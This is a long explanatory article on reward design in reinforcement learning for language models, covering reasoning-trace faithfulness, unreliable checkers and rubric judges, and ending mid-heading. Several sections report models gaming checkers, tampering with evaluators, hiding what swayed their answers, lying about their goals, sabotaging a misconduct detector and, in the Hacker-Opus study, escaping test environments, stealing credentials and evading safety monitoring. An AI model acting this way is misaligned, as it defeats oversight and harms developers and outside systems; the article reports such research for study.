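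One of the tasks is to apply a series of operations, such as mirroring and cropping, to a small grid of numbers. The model got better at this task while its traces shrank to a vague plan that named the operations without carrying them out. A three-billion-parameter Llama model's traces shrank even more on futoshiki, a number puzzle. By the end of training, its entire trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

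To test whether such traces helped the model answer correctly, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average about five points less accurate than the one that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. The model apparently stopped using its traces on tasks it could learn without them.

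CIR and SR both reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The 50-point boundary isn't strict, since both measures also improved on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, where accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 on those problems, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Tasks with clear traces before training also tended to have clear traces afterwards.

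A low CIR isn't always a fault. A model that has learned to solve a puzzle in one step doesn't need a trace, just as a person can multiply 7 by 8 without any working. But the training prompt still makes the model write a trace, which will mislead anyone who reads it as an explanation of how the model got its answer.

### Restoring the link between trace and answer

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For the first, they took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and collected worked solutions from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which they prompted to write as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, and then trained it on correct answers as before. A few dozen examples made a large difference:

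| Worked solutions | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of worked solutions. The model could evidently reason better on these tasks after seeing examples of better reasoning, but rewards based on answers hadn't taught it to do so.

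The second remedy needs no worked solutions. The researchers added CIR or SR to the reward, weighted the same as a correct answer. Adding either one generally raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its trace, so they also tried a stricter version that first deletes any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained.

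The CIR reward is higher when the model gives its final answer a low probability early in the trace, so a model could earn more reward by becoming worse at answering early, without reasoning any better. GPT-4o-mini judged that the new traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, which is somewhat reassuring. On tasks where the model almost never succeeded, neither reward reliably improved accuracy, since neither provides information about how to solve the problem.

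### Whether a model admits what swayed it

A trace can also leave out the real reason for an answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in a prompt without a matching rise in how often they mention the hints.

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to make models disclose such influences. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with added cues pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured option A. They deliberately rewarded the model for choosing the cued wrong answer on 90% of the training questions. The rest had no cue, and on those they rewarded the right answer.

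Before this training, the researchers put some copies of the model through verbalization fine-tuning. They found questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer but the reasoning trace didn't mention the cue. They had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the traces to acknowledge the cue, then fine-tuned those copies on the edited versions. For comparison, they trained other copies to ignore cues. Both methods used only two of the seven cues, and the results below are averages over the other five.

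| Preparation | Followed the cue | Admitted it when it did | Undisclosed cue-following, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Training to admit cues | over 99% | 94% | 6% |

Training a model to ignore cues worked until the faulty reward favored following them. After that, the model followed them as often as the others did and almost never mentioned them. Admitting to following a cue, by contrast, does not lower a reward that depends only on the answer, so reinforcement learning did not discourage it. It even made such admissions more common; before the reward training began, the fine-tuned model had admitted only 43% of its cue-following.

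In their summary for Scale AI, where much of this work took place, Siegel and Turpin present transparent misbehaviour as a practical alternative to perfect alignment. The experiment supports a narrower claim, partly because the held-out cues resembled the two used in preparation. By the end, the model also reported a cue nearly every time. This was accurate here because it followed the cue nearly every time, but a monitor learns little from a model that always reports one. Midway through training, the model's admissions distinguished cases where a cue had influenced it from cases where none had with a balanced accuracy of 77%, where chance is 50%, but this later dropped to 57%. The admissions also became less informative, often mentioning a cue without saying what the model would otherwise have answered.

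### The case that correct answers reward sound reasoning

A trace that matters and hides nothing may still contain a bad argument. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the most detailed case that RLVR improves arguments even though it rewards only answers. (The first author is not the Wen who led the study of misled human judges.)

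Their theorem assumes that a sound trace is more likely to reach the right answer than an unsound one. Call those two probabilities $\alpha$ and $\beta$, let $p$ be the share of traces that are sound, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups of answers, the average GRPO advantages are

$$\bar A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \bar A_{\text{unsound}}=-\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

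If $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, training makes sound traces more likely on average. In the earlier example, the model was right 40% of the time, with sound reasoning behind 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. This gives $p=0.44$, $\alpha\approx0.73$ and $\beta\approx0.14$, so sound traces get an average advantage of +0.67 and unsound ones get −0.52.

Wen and colleagues expect the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to widen as training proceeds, but on a single question it should narrow. As wrong answers disappear, the unsound traces that remain are the ones that reach the right answer anyway, so $\beta$ climbs towards 1 and training favours sound reasoning less. Only the effect of other questions can keep the gap open. The prime-number shortcut violates the assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, because it was right as often as the sound method. Wen and colleagues acknowledge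 that RLVR can reinforce bad reasoning in such cases and suggest human feedback as a possible correction.

### Counting only the answers with good arguments

The experiment addresses a puzzle about RLVR. Researchers often measure Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled answers is right. When K is large, starting models often catch up with trained ones, as in the experiments with self-made coding tasks. Some researchers conclude from this that training adds no new solutions.

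Wen and colleagues reply that many of the starting model's successes are lucky. This argument is partly convincing for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program making 1,024 random guesses per problem would find the right answer at least once on 64% of problems. Wen and colleagues therefore count an answer only if the reasoning is also correct and complete, and call this measure CoT-Pass@K.

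DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by RLVR. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, it stayed clearly ahead of the original model on the stricter measure at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was none on Minerva, a test with many physics problems.

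There were too many long solutions to check by hand, so an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output judged them. The researchers took several verdicts on each solution, tried lenient and strict ways of combining them, and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves. The judge might still favour long, explicit solutions like those it was trained on. Solutions also had to be complete to pass, so some of the starting model's failures may have been omissions rather than mistakes.

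In a training run by the same researchers, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, which supports the theorem. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, and a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. This is expected if training puts less pressure on the model to reason soundly once its answers are right.

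### Two problems with a known method of solution

Competition mathematics makes it hard to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) chose two problems for which a program can check more than the final number. In activity scheduling, the model has to pick as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. The standard method is to sort the activities by finishing time and take each one that doesn't clash with the last one chosen. The other problem is to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is its length, 3.

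Each puzzle had exactly one best selection, so the researchers could check whether the model had found the right items as well as the right count. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for the count alone, then sampled 256 answers to each test puzzle and took the most common. In scheduling, the count was right on 68% of puzzles, up from 24%. The full selection was right on 34%, up from 0.4%, which suggests that training on the count also taught the model something about choosing the items.

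On subsequences, by contrast, the same reward led the model to stop writing any reasoning within a few updates and give only a short final answer. Its counts improved, but it remained poor at naming the items. A small bonus for keeping to the format brought the reasoning text back but did not fix the model's choice of items.

The two studies are easier to reconcile given how hard their answers are to guess. These lists had at most 16 items, so the count is a small number and a rough estimate will often be right. In the theorem's terms, $\beta$ is high and the advantage of sound reasoning is small. An AIME answer is much harder to guess. A complete selection is also harder to guess than a count, and when Alam and Rastogi rewarded the selection instead, the share of fully correct schedules rose from 34% to about 72%, and the share of fully correct subsequences rose from about 8% to just over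 40%. Developers can therefore get better reasoning from an answer-based reward by asking for an answer that bad reasoning rarely produces.

The models that succeeded at scheduling often began their traces by listing the activities in what looked like order of finishing time. After training on full selections, that list was exactly right only about 2% of the time, far less often than the schedule that followed, so the model can't have been carrying out the standard method as written. It might still have made some use of a partly sorted list, since about half of the items were in the correct relative order.

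Rewarding the sorted list directly taught the model to give the list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. If this reward lasted only 10 updates, the model recovered once it was rewarded for the right count instead. After 30 updates, it did not recover, even on its training puzzles. Rewarding a step in the textbook method evidently does not guarantee that the model will use the step for its purpose.

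Alam and Rastogi also argue that training strengthened shallow heuristics. A statistical model could predict the trained models' subsequence counts from simple features of each list, with an $R^2$ of 0.74 to 0.87 (1 is perfect prediction), compared with about zero for the starting model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the features included quantities from a standard algorithm for finding the correct length, so a perfect solver's answers would also have been predictable. The missing reasoning and the wrong selections are better reasons for doubt.

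### Grading proofs and checking steps

A more direct approach is to base part of the reward on the argument. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training but turned to them in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025). Experts first scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound but had minor gaps or errors, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained a language model to list the faults in a proof and match the expert's score. Since a grader can reach the right score while inventing faults, another model checked whether the listed faults were real.

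DeepSeek then used the grader's scores to reward a model that writes proofs. That model also had to assess its own proof, and it earned a higher reward for admitting a real fault than for claiming the proof was perfect. As the model improved, DeepSeek replaced the experts' scores with repeated automatic grading of new proofs. The method starts from human raters but uses them to train a grader of arguments. A flawed proof still gets full marks if the grader and its checker both overlook the mistake.

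Formal proof checkers don't overlook invalid steps, but they need the problem in a formal language. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) applies one to logic puzzles written in ordinary English, where the model must decide whether some premises make a statement true, false or unknown. The system translates each puzzle into Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The model then writes three sections, one arguing that the statement is true, one that it is false and one that the premises don't settle it. The first two include a formal proof if the model claims to have one.

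Each section has its own reward, which affects only the tokens in that section, on top of a shared reward for the final answer and format. If the model correctly concludes that the statement is true but its proof fails, the section for "true" is rewarded for the verdict but not for the proof, whereas ordinary GRPO would have rewarded every line.

Chen and colleagues are candid about what this leaves unchecked:

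- Lean can't tell whether the translation is faithful. One of their puzzles includes the premise that a man called Elian "either lacks refinement or has good taste", and the Lean version allows both to be true. That choice makes no difference to this puzzle, but it could to another.
- A failed proof doesn't establish that no proof exists, so the checker never confirms the answer "unknown".
- The checker tests the formal proof and not the English sentences around it, which could contain errors or give a different argument.

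Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of puzzles rose from 80.7% to 90.0% when it received the puzzles in Lean form, before any training. Ordinary GRPO raised that to 92.7%, and random rewards did nearly as well, at 91.9%. The separate rewards for each section reached 93.7%, and letting the model repair failed proofs with Lean's error messages brought the full system to 96.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from translation and repair, and little came from the content of the reward. The test set contained only puzzles that had passed Lean's checks during preparation, so the system was never tested on one it couldn't formalise. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the English reasoning was sound.

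*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that reward hacking also persists under step-by-step supervision, through what it calls "logical camouflage".

### Why a reward of 1 or 0 encourages guessing

Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. Under the usual reward, answering scores $p$ on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above 0.

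When wrong answers and abstentions both earn a reward of 0, GRPO trains the model not to express doubt. Suppose that out of eight responses to a question, two are right, three are wrong and three say "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer or abstention gets −0.58. Training therefore discourages honest doubt as strongly as it discourages error. On questions the model never gets right, where abstaining would be most useful, all the rewards are 0 and the responses produce no update. The model can still learn to guess on those questions, because training on other questions changes the same parameters.

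A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If an error costs $c$ points, answering earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average, which is greater than zero only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=1$ the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident, with $c=3$ when it is more than 75% confident, and with $c=9$ when it is more than 90% confident. Here are the eight responses again, with a penalty of 3:

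| Response | Advantage, reward 1 or 0 | Advantage, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.73 | +1.11 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.52 |
| Wrong answer | −0.58 | −1.26 |

The model was right in two of its five attempts, well below the 75% threshold. Attempting an answer now has an average advantage of −0.31, so training pushes the model towards abstaining on this question. The right penalty depends on how harmful a mistake would be, which can't be determined from an answer key. For example, the penalty should be higher for pharmacy questions than for quiz questions, so that the model guesses less often.

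### Paying for accurate confidence

A penalty teaches a single threshold, whereas users may want to know how sure the model is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. If $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=r-(q-r)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the average reward is $p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so it peaks when $q$ equals $p$. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 with a stated confidence of 70% and 0.40 with a stated confidence of 100%.

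With the best choice of $q$, the average reward is $p^2$, so the model still gains by giving the answer most likely to be right. This requires the first term in the formula, because with the Brier penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving answers certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR made calibration worse, while their combined reward improved it without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions outside the training set. But good calibration alone is a modest achievement. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

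The method also needs ground truth. If the majority vote decided which answers counted as right, the model would learn to predict how often its own answers agree, and it would report high confidence in any wrong answer it gave consistently. The answer "unknown" in the logic puzzles is a claim about what the premises imply, not a report of the model's uncertainty, so a model can give it with complete confidence and be wrong.

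### Small open models and large ones

Nearly all these measurements come from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The incentives are the same at any size, because under a reward of 1 or 0 a lucky guess scores the same whichever model makes it. But how often a model responds by guessing, hiding a cue or writing an empty trace may depend on its size, and the small models already differ among themselves. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, most tasks ended with low scores on both measures at 1.5 billion parameters, while SR generally improved at 7 billion.

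Greater ability could push CIR in either direction. A stronger model can solve more problems without a trace, so more of its written reasoning might have no effect on its answers. But developers also give stronger models harder problems, and the models may need the trace to solve those, as the small model seemed to on hard mathematics. Large models also rarely go straight from instruction tuning to rewards on answers. DeepSeek first trained R1 on readable worked examples, which resembles the remedy that worked on the puzzles with only 64 traces.

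Disclosure may similarly depend on difficulty. Turpin and colleagues point out that their cues were simple enough to follow without written reasoning. If exploiting a flaw took several steps of planning, a model might have to write the plan down, where a monitor could read it. They add that a model taught to discuss such exploits might discover some it would otherwise have missed.

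## Experiments with checkers that can be fooled

Checkers make mistakes, and the damage depends more on the kind of mistake than on the number. Errors that a model can't exploit mostly slow its training. If the model can learn to trigger an error, its reward can keep rising while it gets worse at the task. In two experiments at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, though how far the misbehavior spread differed between the two experiments.

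### Correct answers that checkers reject

A checker makes a false negative when it rejects a correct answer and a false positive when it accepts a wrong one. Programs that compare a final answer with a key mostly make false negatives. They may reject "3 hours", for example, if the key reads "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on a reasoning model's answers to mathematics questions, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of the correct answers on average. They rejected 22% of correct answers on one hard set of problems, and one checker rejected more than half of the correct answers to general science questions. The checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because the problems that only those models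 can solve tend to have answers that are hard to match by rule.

A checker's accuracy depends heavily on how the developer sets it up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of common mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the key. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

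False negatives withhold reward from correct answers, which slows training and can leave the model permanently slightly worse. *TinyV* (2025) describes a small language model that rechecks answers the rules rejected. Training converged faster with it, and Gupta and Joshi reported that it raised final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points from a similar setup, and longer training with the rules alone did not close the gap.

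Models can also learn to avoid false negatives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tried an extreme case in which the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both then improved at the task.

### How much signal an unreliable checker leaves

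Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker as a noisy channel. Let $r^*$ be the reward an answer deserves and $\tilde r$ the reward it gets. If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects a right one with probability $\rho_1$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r^*$$

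Right answers therefore earn $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ more than wrong ones on average. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collected for the MATH-500 problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so the difference in average reward was 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so the difference was 0.50. If the errors are random, they shorten each training step without changing its direction, as in the experiment with randomly flipped rewards.

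A developer who knows both rates can undo the shrinkage by using $(\tilde r-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$ as the reward. For the language model above, an accepted answer would earn 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67, so the average reward would be 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO would cancel this correction when it rescales rewards within a group, so Cai and colleagues apply their own correction after that step.

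Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 when all rewards were correct and 72.0% when the rewards on 40% of questions were reversed. The result is less impressive because Qwen2.5 models had probably seen the test questions, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. A checker's errors may also not be random. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a language model used as a checker may be more lenient towards answers containing certain phrases, in which case the error rates will change as the model in training learns to use those phrases.

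### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Tests for code often let mistakes through. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, while an extended version has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) used the two sets to measure how weak tests affect training. One group of runs rewarded programs that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the extra ones. Everything else was the same, including the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

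The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points but did almost no harm. After 400 steps, models trained on them were 0.2 points less accurate on new exercises, and the true gap was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. About half of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones had real bugs, and the rest failed for no good reason. The share of such programs was as high at the start of training as later, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests evidently rewarded mistakes the model already made without teaching it to look for new ones.

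Larger software tasks have more serious problems. SWE-Gym is a collection of real bug reports from GitHub, each with hidden tests taken from the fix that the project's programmers accepted. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two leading language models look for faulty tests, and counted a fault only if running code confirmed it. On 55% of 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a reasonable fix, for example because they called a private function that the bug report never mentioned.

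The audit also found that 26% of the patches that passed were wrong. Two of the researchers judged 15 of those patches without seeing the audit's verdicts. One agreed with the audit on only 10 of them, and the other on 12. Because of this disagreement, and because another 37% of passing patches were unclear, the true share of wrong patches could be higher or lower.

A model's failure on these bug-fixing tasks is weak evidence that it lacks the ability to solve them. Among tasks that a nine-billion-parameter model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to a bug report to state a missing requirement raised the model's successes on that task from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

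Replacing or repairing such tasks helped. Models trained on 512 audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference, consistent with the result on short exercises. At this scale, false negatives in coding tests seem to do more harm than false positives, provided the wrong programs are honest mistakes.

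### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

False positives do much more damage when the model can produce them at will. Egashira and colleagues showed this by planting errors in a checker for decimal sums, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A model trained with an accurate checker reached 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

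The two words led to different behaviour. The model that earned rewards for "Certainly" put the word in front of its usual working. The one that earned them for "python" wrote code, which it couldn't run, and then invented the output. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by the average advantage that responses containing the word would have received from an accurate checker. As an illustration, suppose four of eight responses contain "python" and one of those is right, while three of the other four are right. The faulty checker rewards all four "python" responses and three of the others:

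| Responses | Right answers | Average advantage, accurate checker | Average advantage, faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with "python" | 1 | −0.50 | +0.38 |
| Four without | 3 | +0.50 | −0.38 |

The planted error reverses the direction of training. The error would do less harm if responses with the word were as good as the rest, but the model would still stop improving once every response contained the word, because equal rewards produce no update.

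A checker that makes few errors before training can still lead to bad results. In another test, the checker accepted approximate answers, either on both sides of the true value or on only one. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, probably because it steadily pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. Switching to an accurate checker at every tenth step rescued most runs that had levelled off. Preventing collapse required an accurate checker at every second step, and even then the model usually kept its trick for fooling the checker and learned to combine it with correct working.

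Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand, but models also learn to exploit such weaknesses on their own during training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to recognise correct answers that the rules had missed. On a fixed set of examples, it found 62% of them, up from 49% before fine-tuning. When they used this checker to reward another model in training, the reward surged after about 450 iterations, and accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The model in training had learned to get answers accepted by writing a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish.

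The checker had the same kind of weakness before fine-tuning, but no model exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect the models they trained were too weak to find it. If so, experiments with small models will underestimate the problem. One alternative, a checker that gives a verdict without writing reasoning first, went through a full training run without being fooled.

Some training setups let the model alter the tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed in its first attempts to cheat and returned to honest work for a while. By the end, it was tampering with its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Such cheating took hold most easily when honest work was rarely rewarded, as happens when tests reject correct fixes. Models can also learn to cheat from examples. In another experiment, researchers first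 fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Cheating that spreads to other conduct

A model that learns to overwrite its tests may also learn something more general about how to behave. Anthropic had already used a controlled setting to study how gaming a task's specification might develop into worse conduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, studied this in programming environments from the company's real training runs.

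The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks where the manipulation worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to follow safety rules, although nobody had trained it to do so.

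When a user asked about its goals, the model planned in its reasoning trace to hide its real aim with a plausible lie. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it deliberately produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct. This sabotage is more troubling than a failed programming task because developers increasingly use models for this kind of work.

Ordinary RLHF made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved on programming tasks, so a developer who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

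The hints meant the model didn't have to discover the cheats itself, so the experiment can't show how often cheating would arise without hints. It does show that cheating on code can lead to misconduct with no obvious connection to code.

### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a remedy they call inoculation prompting. During training, they told the model in its system prompt (the standing instructions it reads before each task) that manipulating the reward was allowed. The model still cheated, but it showed far less misconduct elsewhere. Strict instructions not to cheat produced the most misconduct.

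The proposed explanation is that the model treats permitted cheating as a different kind of act. If the model is rewarded for writing code that merely fools the tests when its instructions forbid this, training reinforces disobedience along with the trick. When the instructions allow the trick, the same code earns the same reward, but training doesn't reinforce disobedience.

An earlier experiment supports this reading. Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Training did not cause this wider misconduct when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. In both experiments, the context in which the model wrote bad code apparently mattered more than the code itself.

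This means that a sterner warning, the natural response to cheating, helps only if the checker stops rewarding the behaviour. Giving the model permission to cheat doesn't make the reward more accurate, so the model still learns to fool tests when it should be learning to program. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses this method as a backstop when training its Claude models, in case some cheating goes undetected.

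### A model trained on 80 vulnerable environments

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied the same question on a larger scale in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, which Anthropic published in August. They gave a model the size of Opus, Anthropic's line of large models, extensive reinforcement learning on 80 production environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They then compared the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, with a copy saved before this training.

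Hacker-Opus learned to cheat on its training tasks. When tested in simulated cybersecurity exercises, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems, including some belonging to outsiders, to get an answer key. In some of these exercises, it continued after concluding that the target was real. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

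Hacker-Opus's misconduct extended beyond computer security. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave dangerous weapons advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. It wrote openly in its reasoning traces that it strongly wanted a high score, so someone reading them would have had a good chance of noticing the problem, at least on these tasks.

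When there was no clear grader and no reward for misconduct, the model refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape its developers' control, and it appeared as well aligned as an ordinary Claude model. The researchers could get it to do things it would otherwise refuse by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

They also looked for three more worrying tendencies and found no evidence of them:

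- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or replacement
- sabotage of research, which the model in the 2025 experiment had attempted
- seeking reward beyond the current task, for instance by accepting a low score now to get higher ones later

The comparison with the starting checkpoint is strong evidence that something in the additional training caused the attacks. But Hacker-Opus also had far more reinforcement learning than the checkpoint, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that cheating was the cause. Comparing Hacker-Opus with a copy trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments would separate the two explanations.

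Qi and colleagues report that standard behavioural tests barely revealed that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. If those tests can miss a willingness to attack outside systems, a clean result on self-preservation is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Why the two patterns of spread differ

The 2025 model's misconduct spread to its stated goals and its work on safety research, while Hacker-Opus mostly misbehaved to please a grader.

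| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the model learned to cheat | Hints, then reinforcement on programming tasks | Large-scale reinforcement in 80 vulnerable environments |
| Where it misbehaved | Questions about its goals, safety research, programming | Tasks with a visible grader or a reward for misconduct |
| Where it appeared aligned | Conversation, after RLHF | Tasks without a clear grader |
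| Sabotage of research | Yes | None found |

OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader will reward. Such a model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Hacker-Opus seems to want approval for its own sake. The 2025 model expressed harmful goals of its own and lied to protect them, so it may have been closer to seeking approval as a means to something else.

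The difference may arise because each kind of training shapes behavior in the situations it covers. Conversational training would then teach a model to behave well in conversation, while rewards for cheating would teach it to cheat on graded tasks. This would fit the 2025 model, which behaved well in chats but badly on programming tasks after RLHF. It doesn't fully explain Hacker-Opus, though, which answered a dangerous request when a grader was visible and normally refused it otherwise. The prospect of a grade evidently affected its response more than the subject of the request did.

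The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist offers another explanation, which distinguishes reflexes from plans. A reflex, such as an irritating turn of phrase, needs no thought and appears wherever the model writes. A plan to steal an answer key makes sense only if there is one worth stealing, so it disappears when nobody is grading. This explanation fits Hacker-Opus well but fits the 2025 model poorly, because that model lied to a user when no grade was at stake.

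A third possible explanation is that Hacker-Opus regarded cheating as an accepted way to get through training, so, like the model in the security-class experiment, it had no reason to see itself as a villain. Permission in the prompt may have had the same effect on the 2025 model. Researchers could test this by training copies of Hacker-Opus with prompts that strictly forbid cheating and checking whether their misconduct spreads to ungraded tasks.

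Even if misconduct stays within graded tasks, many ordinary tasks resemble them. When a programmer asks a model to make all the tests pass, for example, the tests act as a grader that the model can see and may be able to alter.

### The objection that the cheating was deliberate

Both Anthropic teams set out to produce a model that cheats. One gave the model hints and the other chose environments for their weaknesses, so neither result shows what would happen in a normal run. Qi and colleagues argue that their training is a plausible stand-in for a real run without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating. The environments came from production, and this time the model learned to cheat at a scale closer to that of commercial training.

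The reply is reasonable, but it concerns a run without precautions. In a mixed run, most environments might reward honest work, and nobody has established what share of them must be vulnerable to produce a model like Hacker-Opus. The audit of SWE-Gym shows that faulty tests are common in one public collection, but a model can't necessarily cheat a test that rejects a good fix.

Another difference, which Chuyifei Zhang points out, is that bugs that slip through weak tests look like honest attempts, so rewarding them may not teach the idea of cheating that seems to drive the wider misconduct. False positives did not increase during those runs, which is consistent with this, but the models were much smaller and may have been unable to devise a cheat.

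Precautions are also imperfect. Qi and colleagues consider cheating very hard to eliminate from large training runs and expect it to get harder as models improve. They recommend attacking environments before training to find weaknesses, monitoring what models do during training, and using methods such as inoculation prompting to limit the harm from any cheating that still occurs. They tentatively suggest that rewarded cheating contributed to recent security incidents involving AI models. When Anthropic assessed its own incidents, it could not identify a single root cause.

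## Experiments with written criteria and AI judges

With rubric rewards, an AI judge grades answers against written criteria. This lets developers train models on medical advice, essays and other work that no checker can score. The method has raised scores on medical and scientific benchmarks. But in longer training runs, models learned to get credit for criteria they hadn't met. A more accurate judge reduced this, but the model trained with it still learned to write long answers that covered more of the listed points and made more false claims.

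### How a rubric becomes a reward

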